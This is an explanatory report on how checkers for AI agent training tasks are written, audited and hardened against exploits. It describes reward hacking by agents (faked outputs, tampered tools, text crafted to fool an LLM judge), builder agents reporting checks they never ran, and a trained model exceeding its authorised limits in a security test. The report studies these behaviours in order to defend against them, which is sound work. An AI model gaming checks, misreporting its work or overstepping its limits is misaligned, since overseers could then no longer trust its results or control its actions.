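Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can write a good checker for an existing task. They gave a coding agent the task and its starting environment, but no solution or example attempts, and had it write a checker. They then ran this checker on attempts such as the reference solution, an empty run and a reference solution with one line missing, and compared its verdicts with those of the official checker. They first removed the tasks and attempts on which they had found the official verdict wrong.

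Eight set-ups used the same model, GLM-5.2, but differed in the software and instructions around it. One, Veritas, adds nine principles for writing checkers, a library of professional rules and a list of the evidence the checker will receive. The table gives kappa, with a missing verdict counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the other seven | Worst of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
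| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Two runs of the same set-up on τ²-bench differed by up to 0.083, so Veritas's narrow lead over the best alternative could be chance. The gap between the best and worst set-ups is too wide to be chance, so the surrounding software matters a great deal even when the model stays the same. Part of the gap comes from checkers that never ran. On Terminal-Bench, a tool called pi had the highest kappa, 0.67, on the attempts it judged, but it gave no verdict on 67 of 189.

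When the generated checkers did run, most of their errors were false fails. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers rejected 97% of the empty runs and 89% of the damaged results that the official tests reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. One cause is that a model may write a guessed answer into the checker. In a comparison with other models, two of the checkers for a task about proteins contained guessed answers and rejected the only correct solution. Giving the model more information can make the problem worse. Without the nine principles, which discourage needlessly exact comparisons, Veritas's kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts.

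By contrast, the faults in the official checkers mostly made them too lenient. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, 36 of 106 checkers gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers removed a block of its changes. On Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 checkers accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. Of the suspected faults there that remained after a review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. This is probably because developers run their checkers on a reference solution, which exposes many false fails, but seldom run them on solutions that are almost right.

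These findings limit what can be concluded from the kappa figures. Most of the attempts were artificial, and the generated checkers were compared with official verdicts, not human judgements. If an official checker was too lenient and the researchers missed it, a generated checker that was correctly stricter would have scored lower.

### Why false passes matter more on hard tasks

For training, the important question is how many of the attempts that earn a reward deserve it. If the agent succeeds at a rate s, and the checker passes a share r of the real successes and a share f of the failures, then the share of passes that are real is

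rs / (rs + f(1 − s)).

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested several ways of judging agents that use phones and computers, measuring the share of real successes (r) and the share of failures (f) that each one passed. In one, a model writes a script for each task and runs it once on the device's final state. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, these scripts passed 84.8% of the real successes and 16.9% of the failures. Of the attempts they passed, 77.8% were real successes.

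If the tasks were harder and the agent succeeded in only 100 of 1,000 attempts, the scripts would pass about 85 of the 100 successes and 152 of the 900 failures. Only 85 of the 237 passes, or about 36%, would then be real, and the rest would reward failed attempts. The share of real passes may be closer to 33%, because the other numbers in the same row imply that the scripts passed 8 of 41 failures, or 19.5%. For 90% of passes to be real at this success rate, the false-pass rate would have to fall to about 1%.

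The calculation assumes that f stays the same on harder tasks, but a measured case is consistent with its result. On ScienceBoard, a benchmark that uses scientific software, the agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, and only 50.9% of the attempts that the generated scripts passed were correct. Sun and colleagues explain that scripts written without inspecting the application can check the wrong place for results. The false-pass rate can also rise during training if the agent learns what a checker misses. None of these figures comes from an agent trained against the checker or from a deliberate attack on it.

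VeriCUA inspects the application first and then writes a list of requirements. It checks each requirement using the screen, files or databases, and gives no verdict if the evidence is insufficient. It wrongly passed 5.4% to 13.9% of failed attempts on three benchmarks, compared with 16.9% to 25.9% for the generated scripts. However, it used more than twice as many tokens as the scripts on a set of AndroidWorld tasks, and it left 18% to 30% of attempts undecided. With VeriCUA's AndroidWorld figures, 56% of the passes in the example above would be real successes.

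The official verdicts used to calculate these rates also contain errors. Sun and colleagues gave a model from another family 81 recorded attempts on which VeriCUA and the official checker disagreed, without showing it either verdict. Its judgement matched VeriCUA's on 51 attempts and the official checker's on 20, and it reached no firm verdict on the other 10. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, they estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false passes were real successes, which would lower its false-pass rate there from 13.9% to about 5%.

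VeriCUA agreed with human labels on 87.2% of 1,019 recorded attempts, but on only 70.4% of a hard subset. A single call to the same model agreed on 87.0% overall and 57.0% of the hard subset, while a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% and 69.7%. VeriCUA's extra inspection therefore helps mainly with difficult cases, and a better model can provide much of the same benefit.

### One specification for the task and its checker

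Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, call the disagreement between the parts of a task "artifact drift". They blame it on the practice of writing the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the checker separately. In their system, a person who knows a business process describes it, and an engineer turns the description into a constraint program, which lists the decisions, the rules and usually a quantity to minimise. For each setting θ of the program's parameters, such as prices and stock levels, a solver looks for a solution that it can certify as the best possible. Ordinary code then generates all four parts,

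(I_θ, E_θ, x*_θ, V_θ),

where I is the instruction, E the environment, x* the certified solution and V the checker.

In one of the resulting tasks, four customers have ordered 32 sound panels and the warehouse holds 27. The fastest supplier could deliver the missing five in three days, but its price would break a rule that the profit margin on new purchases must be at least 28.7%. The solver's plan uses a slower supplier and buys 11 panels, the smallest order that supplier accepts. The instruction states the margin rule because the instruction and the checker come from the same specification. If the rule had been only in the checker, an agent could have chosen the fast supplier and failed without knowing why.

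Rana and Ivanov generated 300 tasks this way. On every task, doing nothing scored zero and the solver's solution scored full marks. They also searched 16,159 attempts for any that met every constraint and still beat the certified optimum, which would have revealed an error in the program or the checker, and found none.

A shared specification can still be wrong. If it leaves out a business rule, the instruction, the solution and the checker all leave it out too, and all these tests still pass. The solver would also exploit the rule's absence, so agents wouldn't beat its optimum. The main protection is the knowledge of the people who write and review the specification. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours on this, which was enough for 29 kinds of workflow because the same program generates many tasks. The approach suits work whose outcome is recorded in a database, but it would not suit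 a negotiation.

Where no specification exists, developers can still test a checker with an empty run and a reference solution, as Prime Intellect's replay does. But these tests can miss faulty checkers. In τ²-bench, 33 of the 122 airline and banking checkers that rejected an empty run accepted at least one near-miss, such as the reference solution with a step removed. On average, those 33 rejected only 53% of the near-misses. Zhang and colleagues also added a harmless step to the reference solution to see whether the checker would still accept it.

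An empty-run test that discards every task whose checker passes an unchanged database will also discard tasks in which the agent should refuse a request, unless the checker reads what the agent told the customer as well. An agent trained on the remaining tasks would get little practice at refusing.

### A judge that reads the database and the record

In Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues considered using code alone to judge success, but decided against it. Code works only when success can be defined exactly and observed in the database. Generated applications also time out or update only part of their data, and a check based only on the result may attribute these faults to the agent. Their language-model judge therefore uses both the code's findings and the record of the agent's actions to choose between "completed", "partially completed", "agent error" and "environment error". The last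 label lets developers separate a broken application from a poor attempt. Wang and colleagues conclude that this combination is more robust than code alone.

Reading the record introduces a different risk, because the record includes the agent's own account of what it did. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Veritas's instructions therefore give priority to the database and allow the record to be used only for things the database can't show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation. VeriCUA has a similar rule that an agent's claim can prompt a further check but can't prove success. A judge like Agent World Model's could also put the database first and still use the record to recognise a broken tool.

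Model judges can also be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas uses one to score all its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the same answers twice, with the temperature at zero, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Code that compares two databases would normally give the same verdict each time.

### Errors that survive when one model writes both

In most of the systems described so far, one model writes both the task description and the checker, and often the data and the reference solution too. This avoids some accidental differences between them, but the same mistake can then appear in several parts. The table lists a test for each kind of mismatch and a way the test can miss it.

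| Mismatch | A test that can reveal it | How it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Success already true at the start | An empty run | Some trivial action, such as opening a page, satisfies the checker |
| Impossible goal | A reference solution that uses the agent's own tools | The solution relies on a fact that the agent never receives |
| Omitted requirement | An attempt that skips the requirement | The model overlooked the requirement, so it doesn't think of skipping it |
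| Extra hidden requirement | A different correct solution | The model's alternatives all follow the same unstated assumption |
| Evidence the checker can't see | Two attempts that differ only in the unseen part | The model writes the test as if the checker could see everything |

Anyone can find some of these errors, such as the faulty checker for OMNI-EPIC's cube-pushing task, by comparing the description with the code. A second model could probably find many of them too. If the description and the code leave out the same requirement, however, finding the omission requires information from elsewhere, such as a company's policy, the behaviour of a real application or the experience of a person who does the work.

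A little outside information helped with the airline booking. With Veritas's additions, the same coding agent searched the rule library and found a rule from another airline task that gives silver members flying economy two free bags. The customer was a silver member in basic economy, so the rule didn't quite apply. The agent reasoned that the cheaper fare probably allowed one bag fewer and correctly required one bag. This was partly a guess, but the agent had learned from the rule that the allowance depends on membership, which it could not have learned from the bookings.

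## Adversarial tests and automatic repair

Comparing a checker's verdicts with human or official verdicts measures how often it misjudges attempts already collected. But the agent keeps producing new attempts during training, and behaviour that wrongly passes the checker can become common even if it was rare at first.

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a checker by chance once in every 1,000 attempts. A test on 200 ordinary attempts has an 82% chance of missing the flaw, while a training run of 10,000 attempts is almost certain to find it. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to exploit such a flaw during reinforcement learning. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex code-like text, which led the language model judging them to pass failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this.

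Developers can look for such flaws before training by asking a capable model to find an exploit, meaning a way to pass without doing the task.

### An audit of 1,860 tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., October 2026) reports an audit of five collections of command-line tasks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for each task and asked them to pass its checker by a shortcut. The models couldn't read the checker's code. Another language model reviewed the 4,848 passing attempts and classified 75% of them as exploits. The exploits covered 409 of the 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The researchers inspected the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes in the classification.

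In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,632 exploits by type. In 2,243 of them, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but did none of the real work. For example, one script that was supposed to diagnose failing disks based its diagnosis on the names of the test files. Other agents faked the expected output or replaced tools that the checker relied on.

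SETA, the largest of the five collections, is machine-written. According to *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the instructions, software set-up, solutions and tests, starting mostly from questions that people had asked and answered online. This describes the July release, but the audit used a January release.

People wrote most of the tasks in the other four collections. Terminal-Bench describes its original tasks as hand-crafted and human-verified, and *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that experts built Terminal-Bench Pro by hand. Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that people and models extensively checked every task in version 2.0 of its benchmark, yet 47 of the 89 tasks had exploits. It is less clear who wrote the last collection, OpenThoughts-TB-dev, but it adds only 50 tasks that aren't also in Terminal-Bench.

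In June, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reported the same number of exploits but only 323 exploitable tasks, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The October paper doesn't explain why its count of exploitable tasks is higher. The comparison between machine-written and human-written tasks depends on which count is right.

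| Collections | Tasks | Exploitable, June count | Exploitable, October count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA (machine-written) | 1,376 | 238 (17%) | 238 (17%) |
| The other four (mostly written by people) | 484 | 85 (18%) | 171 (35%) |

The human-written tasks were no safer by either count. The collections also differ in subject and difficulty, so this doesn't show that people write worse checkers. An easy task can seem secure because the attacker solves it instead of looking for a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in almost half of its passing attempts, although it was told to find a shortcut.

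The human-written tasks have also changed since the audit. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced a revision of 28 of the 89 tasks, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes the new version as having fewer unknown exploits.

To filter SETA's tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the usual tests with an empty run and a reference solution. They also had a model review any task that every agent failed, in case the tests enforced an unstated rule, and this review removed 94 tasks. These filters were not aimed at exploitable checkers, which let agents pass tasks they should fail.

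### A loop of attacks and repairs

Zeng and colleagues also built a system that repairs exploitable tasks automatically. They describe a task after t repairs as

Tₜ = (I, Rₜ, Vₜ, Oₜ),

where I is the instruction, R the environment in which the agent works, V the checker, and O a list of the files that the checker receives. The instruction never changes, but repairs can alter the other three.

The system starts by separating the checker from the agent. It runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment, notes which files change, and uses them to draw up the list O. From then on, grading happens in a fresh environment that receives only the listed files, so the agent can't tamper with the checker directly. The system then repeats these steps for up to 15 rounds:

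1. An attacking model reads the checker's code and gets up to three tries at passing without doing the task.
2. A judging model decides whether a successful attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
3. A repairing model studies the exploit and proposes a change to the environment, the checker or the list of files.
4. A reviewing model rejects the change if it weakens a real test or alters what counts as finishing the task.
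5. The system replays a set of known honest solutions, all of which must still pass.
6. A solving model attempts the task honestly from the instructions alone, and must also pass.

If a repair fails one of the last three steps, the repairing model gets the reasons and can try again. Otherwise the repaired task becomes the target of the next attack. The loop can stop early if all three attacks in a round fail.

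The last three steps are necessary because a checker can block every exploit by rejecting every submission, including honest ones. Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem with KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. To save money, they tested repairs only against a reference solution. The repairs gradually blocked the standard way of submitting a program, which the reference solution didn't use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 98% to 0%, and the researchers then had to have the repairs loosened.

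Replaying several solutions can miss the same kind of error. In one task in the October study, a repair passed all 11 replays but omitted from the list a file that a new honest solution needed. The solving model's attempt failed, and the next version of the repair restored the file.

A SETA task about shutting down background programs needed four repairs. The first attack faked the records of a shutdown, so the repair made the checker observe the programs themselves. Later attacks altered or impersonated those programs. After the fourth repair, the attacking model found no further way to fool the checker, and neither did Claude Opus 5 in three separate tries.

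### Success rates before and after repair

GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired the Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra did the same for KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues then tested the results with three stronger models. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded, with three attempts of each kind per task.

| Tasks | Kind of attempt | Original | Separate grading only | After all repairs |
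|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| | Attack without the checker's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| | Attack with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA (155) | Honest | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| | Attack without the checker's code | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Attack with the checker's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| KernelBench (53) | Honest | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
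| | Attack without the checker's code | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Attack with the checker's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |

The high starting rates aren't typical of these collections, because the researchers picked Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks that they already knew to be exploitable.

Separate grading worked well against attacks that interfere with the checker or its tools. It alone cut Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 95.4% to 18.3% when the model was given descriptions of published exploits of this kind. But a faked result can reach the checker as an ordinary file, and an attacker that has read the checker's code can work out what to fake. The later repairs reduced these attacks more than separate grading did, though many still worked. On the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, the three stronger models succeeded in 40% to 63% of attacks when they could read the checker. At least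 one of Opus 5's three attacks succeeded on 72% of those tasks and on 87% of the SETA tasks.

The model fees were roughly $1.50 per task for Terminal-Bench and SETA, not counting some of the judging and reviewing. That is more than it costs to generate a whole environment with Agent World Model, but little compared with the cost of training on a faulty one.

### Can a weaker model check for a stronger one?

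Developers have to build environments with existing models, even though the models trained in those environments may be more capable. Zeng and colleagues argue that a weaker model can make up for this gap with better information and more computing time. Their attacking model reads the checker's code, which an agent in training normally can't do, and can keep searching for attacks after every repair.

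Both advantages mattered. When Luna attacked without the code, the repaired tasks were less secure, and Opus 5's success rate without the code was 25.8% instead of 12.1%. Extra rounds also helped, but with diminishing returns. Opus 5's success rate with the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 63.1% over the next 13. In the June study, repairs by Gemini 3 Flash similarly reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 39% to 17% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks.

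These results depend on the stronger model knowing less about the checker. An agent in training may not read the code, but it receives a reward for each of thousands of attempts, and it can gradually learn from those rewards what the checker tests. It therefore probably knows more than one kind of attacker in the table and less than the other. The difference in ability was also modest, since Luna and the strongest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, belong to the same generation. The studies show that weaker models can find and repair many flaws that stronger ones would exploit, but not that this would hold across a much larger gap in ability.

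No amount of searching can secure some tasks. Zhong and colleagues give the example of securely erasing a file inside a container, which the checker can't distinguish from ordinary deletion because both leave the container looking the same.

### An auditor told to distrust the builder

Environments can also be badly built in ways unrelated to exploits, and the agent that built an environment may not judge it reliably. Some pipelines still rely on that agent for the first check. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one such pipeline, which turns web pages into command-line tasks.

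*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses separate agents to build and audit environments. The builder, a version of Claude Opus, installs a real application, fills it with data, and collects screenshots and logs as evidence that everything works. Without an auditor, builders often stopped early, used placeholder data or reported checks they had never made. An auditor with the same tools therefore compares the evidence with a list of requirements. The auditor is told that the builder is probably misleading it, and that it should ignore all code comments and trust screenshots over claims. The builder fixes the faults the auditor reports, and the auditor checks again.

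In a sales application, the auditor found that a screenshot labelled as the starting view, a board of sales leads, showed a blank form. This mismatch would have made an agent's task hard to judge.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared auditors that used the same model as the builder with auditors that used a different one. Across 10 applications, both found all the critical problems, but the different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment, mostly minor or moderate. In a program for medical laboratories, the builder's own model accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the set-up script and found that the data were invented, despite a comment attributing them to a real source. The experiment didn't compare auditors with and without the instruction to distrust the builder, so the value of that instruction is unknown. The counts would also leave out any problems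 that both models missed.

The audit also covers only part of the final collection. A cheaper model wrote most of the 12,103 tasks from a few examples per application, and for those tasks an automatic check of the opening screen replaced the full audit.

### Shared blind spots

If a builder, an attacker and a judge each overlook 20% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of flaws get past all three. If they overlook the same flaws, 20% get past, and the second and third models add nothing. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. This is consistent with Gym-Anything, where a different model found extra problems.

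A judge's mistakes are especially harmful in the repair loop, because the repairing model never receives an exploit that the judge takes for an honest solution. In the final measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which successful attacks, including its own, were exploits. Any exploit that Sol mistook for honest work would make the repaired tasks look safer than they are.

Zhong and colleagues argue that similarity between the attacker and the agent in training can also be an advantage, because an attacker from the same generation will tend to find the exploits that the agent would have found. This is reasonable at the start of training, but later the agent will have changed, and training will have rewarded whichever exploits the attacker missed.

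Adversarial tests can miss faults that the attackers aren't looking for. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct solutions to two benchmarks and ran them through the official checkers. Neither checker passed an edit that left the task undone or gave a wrong value. But in AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, the checker passed an agent that sent a coworker the same payment request twice. In WorkArena, which uses office software, the checker passed all 36 forms in which an unrequested field had been filled in, at least when it ran only once, after submission.

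The duplicate request doesn't change the agent's score, so nothing would lead a search for undeserved rewards to try it. Separate grading doesn't help because the agent never alters the checker. Adding a line of code that counts the new records fixed the problem, rejecting every duplicate and accepting every correct solution. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers, so the results show that such faults exist but not how common they are.

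### When the attacker finds nothing

After the repairs, Opus 5 failed in all three of its attacks without the code on 201 of the 295 tasks it had originally exploited. Three failures are weak evidence that a given task was fixed. An exploit that works one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and three failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

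Repeating the same kind of attack may not uncover an exploit. On one KernelBench task, 49 attacks without access to the checker's code all missed an exploit that attackers with access found twice. On another, the loop stopped after Terra failed three times, but Opus 5 later found an exploit. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the end of a search as a result about one attacker and its budget, not as a guarantee that no exploit remains.

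An attacker's failure to find flaws would be more informative if developers knew what share of flaws it usually finds. They could estimate this by planting known flaws in some tasks and counting how many it discovers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants exploits to measure how often agents cheat, and notes that its method observes only the exploits it planted. An attacker's score on planted flaws would have the same limitation. It wouldn't show how well the attacker finds the most worrying flaws, which are of kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

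Regular attacks are still useful as a filter. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes an automated version for Terminal-Bench, in which a model tries to cheat on every newly submitted task. A successful exploit proves that the task has a fault, and its author can repair it before any agent trains on it.

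## What developers report about checking generated environments

Most of the checkers in the last two sections came from benchmarks and open collections, which outsiders can download and test. Companies that train large models keep most of their environments private, so outsiders learn about their checks mainly from interviews and the companies' own reports.

### What buyers and sellers say

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees work for companies that sell environments, for leading AI labs or for newer labs. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In a software task, for example, an agent may find the answer by looking at a later version of the project. One founder said that checking for hacks takes "many many iterations".

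Interviewees also described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A researcher at a newer lab asked how a company can make sure its contractors are "not just using LLMs", which suggests that some tasks sold as human work are partly machine-written. Another researcher complained that most people who copy a website for training have a model write a buggy, useless version. These are the opinions of unnamed people, many with something to sell, and they don't include defect counts.

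Interviewees said most tasks are priced at $200 to $2,000, and one gave a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. The recreated websites described earlier cost $3.60 each, including about 50 tasks. Labour explains only part of the gap, since buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

Auriel W, in *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro* (2026), writes as a buyer who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. In one example, a simulated sales system returns customer records that are several minutes out of date. The agent acts sensibly on them, gets penalised and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W advises developers to read the records of the agent's attempts, separate the model's failures from the environment's, and repair any environment with a failure rate above 5% before blaming the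 model. Agent World Model would probably fail that standard, since models judged that bugs blocked 11.5% to 14% of its tasks.

### The case for paying people

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should spend far more on each task. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells carefully built tasks. They expect an agent to use about 500,000 tokens per attempt, at a market price of $15 per million, with 64 attempts at each task. One training run then costs

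500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

per task. A lab that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on computing, so it makes little sense to save money with a $100 task that gives a poor training signal. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected labs to move away from procedurally generated tasks and from cheap contractors, towards full-time experts.

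The calculation shows that bad tasks are expensive, but it doesn't show that people have to write the good tasks. It equally supports spending on automated checks, and the hardening loop in the last section cost only about $1.50 per task in model fees.

"Human-built" is also a loose description. Mechanize says on a page about its working methods that one engineer is responsible for each task for about a week, but coding agents write most of the code and help analyse other agents' attempts. The engineer supplies the idea, directs the agents and judges their work. Quality assurance takes the most time. The engineer has to use many recorded attempts to explain why leading models fail each task and to show that the fault lies with the models, not the task.

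In one of the company's examples of an unfair failure, the agent was told to "push its work to the main branch when done". The agent made its own copy of the project and pushed the work to the main branch of that copy. The checker looked only at the original project and gave the agent zero.

### How Reflection filtered several million tasks

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, describes a much more automated process in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For reinforcement learning, the company gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. The training run produced over 100 million attempts, roughly 100 per task, so a faulty checker could reward the same mistake many times.

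Reflection found open collections useful early on, but they needed heavy filtering once the model became strong. The company rejected the open terminal tasks it looked at because they weren't good enough. Vendors' tasks were good and difficult but expensive. Reflection concluded that only its own generators offered quality, difficulty and quantity together. It also argues that automation improves with use, because a fault found in one batch leads to better instructions and checks for the next. These are the developer's own judgements, and it gives no defect rates for each source. Generated tasks also had problems; for instance, by the end of Beam's training, one generator's web-search questions were mostly too easy.

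For software tasks, an agent turns a past change to a real project into an exercise and writes a checker, which must fail on the code before the change and pass on the code after it. Other models then review whether the instructions and tests agree. In the stricter of two reviews, the reviewing models don't see the reference solution, since the solver won't have it either. Each review question is put to the model three times, and the task is rejected if any answer raises a valid objection.

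Two further agents can run code. One looks for hidden requirements by writing a different reasonable solution and seeing whether the checker rejects it. The other looks for missing tests by listing what the task requires before it sees the checker, then trying to pass with incomplete or wrong solutions. Making the list first presumably keeps the agent from assuming that the checker tests every requirement.

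Reflection also creates tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working project and asking the solver to rebuild it. The deleted code is a solution known to work, but copies of it can remain elsewhere in the files. Adversarial agents therefore search for leftover code and try to use it to pass the task.

Reflection adds a terminal task to its pool only if the reference solution earns full marks in all five runs and a script that does nothing scores zero in all five. A judging agent then applies more than 15 quality checks. Human experts measure how well these automated checks work, and Reflection revises the checks in response. In one group of generated tasks, the company found that the agent was supposed to treat a program as a black box but could inspect its internals.

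Next, an adversarial agent receives a catalogue of known cheats and tries to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discards every task where this agent succeeds. Discarding a task is simpler than repairing its checker and can't produce a checker that rejects honest solutions, but it loses tasks that a small fix might have saved. The company also drops tasks that a strong model doesn't solve within a set number of attempts, though it acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. The pool may therefore lack some of the hardest valid tasks.

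Varying a task's instructions can also make grading unfair if the checker stays the same. Reflection gives a short and a detailed version of a request to merge two branches of a project. Only the detailed version requires the project's own tests to cover the features from both branches. The checker has to change with the wording so that an agent given the short version isn't penalized for leaving those tests out.

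Reflection kept a web-search question if a strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded. This filter should remove many tasks like the coin toss described earlier, because ability doesn't help with them. But if each model had eight attempts, about 40% of coin-toss tasks would still pass by luck.

The clearest rejection rate is for office tasks, such as reports and spreadsheets. Models from the same family wrote and first judged these tasks, so Reflection added a vote by a model from a different family. Only about 42% of the tasks remained. Some of the rejections may have been mistaken, but the result supports the earlier concern about shared blind spots. No comparable figure exists for the terminal tasks. The number of defective tasks can't be worked out from the overall cut to one million, because that cut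 also removed sound tasks that were too easy or too hard.

Reward hacking continued despite this filtering. During training, another model reviewed software and terminal solutions that had passed their checkers, and any it classified as hacks received no credit. Reflection had to keep updating that model's instructions as Beam found new hacks.

### Reading each attempt twice

*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, puts more emphasis on repair. It describes ten simulated applications, including a bank and an email service, along with two collections of web pages for practising with date pickers and search filters. AI agents do most of the building, testing and repair. Builders write the software and tasks, verifiers test them, triagers group faults that seem to share a cause, and fixers repair them. People write the initial scenarios and supervise the process.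 An application moves to the next stage once at least 95% of the claims about its behaviour pass and no serious fault remains.

The developers use the graded result of each attempt at a task both to find out what the agent needs to learn and to look for defects in the environment. After a failure, the verifiers and triagers check whether the agent could have reached the goal through the interface, whether the records it needed existed, and whether the checker tested the right thing. If the environment, task or checker was at fault, the fixers repair it. The remaining failures show what the agent should practise. In unclear cases the system defaults to repair, but fixers may not reduce a task's requirements to raise the pass rate.

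On the simulated lodging site, agents couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests. The site kept the default number, and the bookings failed. Pandya and colleagues point out that a human tester might use such a control without noticing anything wrong. After the control was repaired, 78% of the affected bookings could be completed, up from 48%. In the chat application, the checkers no longer matched the data, and realigning them raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%.

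A model trained on the first version of the lodging site scored 16.2%, and one trained on the repaired version scored 38.5%. Each was tested on tasks from its own version, so the increase reflects both better training and a fairer test.

Pandya and colleagues use a verifier to judge whether a task is possible, rather than relying on whether a strong model solves it. The verifier operates the interface while reading the application's code and database, so it can distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. This makes it easier to keep difficult tasks that Reflection's filter might discard.

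The search for defects focuses on failures, however, so false passes probably get less attention. The checker also ignores database changes other than the ones it expects. That is reasonable when an agent stars an email while marking it as read, but it could let through side effects like the duplicate payment request in AppWorld.

### A collection with published exclusions

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) announced a collection of about 365,000 tasks in software, terminal work and web research, assembled from 23 existing sets. For several software sets, the company ran the usual tests with a reference solution and with an empty run. It retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones, and published the tasks it dropped so that others could inspect them.

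| Set | Original tasks | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The last figure overstates the number of bad tasks because Prime Intellect dropped entire programming languages whose software setups were broken. Still, the range is wide enough that a developer can tell little from a set's size about how much of it is usable.

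The five checked sets contain about 34,600 tasks, less than a tenth of the advertised total. That total includes all 32,079 original tasks from SWE-rebench V2. Prime Intellect says it hasn't yet validated some of the other sets. It reports that every environment started correctly for the 14,600 tasks in TMax, a terminal set, but a startup test doesn't test the checkers.

The company also acknowledges gaps in its validation. Agents may still be able to tamper with the result, because separate grading is planned but not yet in place. False fails, in which tests reject a correct solution, are harder to detect. Tests taken from a real project may require the exact wording of the original error message and reject an equally good fix. The reference solution always passes such tests because they were written for it. Reflection's search for alternative solutions is better suited to finding this fault.

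### Interests and outside checks

All these developers have a commercial interest in their accounts. Mechanize sells tasks that take a lot of skilled labour, and its essay on cheap tasks ends with a recruitment pitch. Prime Intellect's post promotes its computing services, and Reflection and Microsoft present their own systems. Their admissions of failure are therefore more persuasive than their general claims about quality.

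Published checkers would let outsiders test those claims. Microsoft has released four of its environments with their checkers, but only for evaluation tasks, so outsiders can't audit the tasks its models trained on. Reflection's report includes results from Gray Swan, an outside security company that tested Beam for reward hacking. Beam exceeded its authorised limits in four of five attempts at an exercise it could not complete otherwise. Because Gray Swan tested the trained model, its results can't show which training tasks, if any, encouraged this behaviour.

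European Union law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, including synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2, 2026, providers that don't can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers must also document how they selected and filtered their data and how they detect unsuitable sources and biases. As the Commission and the law firm describe them, these rules don't require anyone to test whether a training task is possible or whether its checker is correct.

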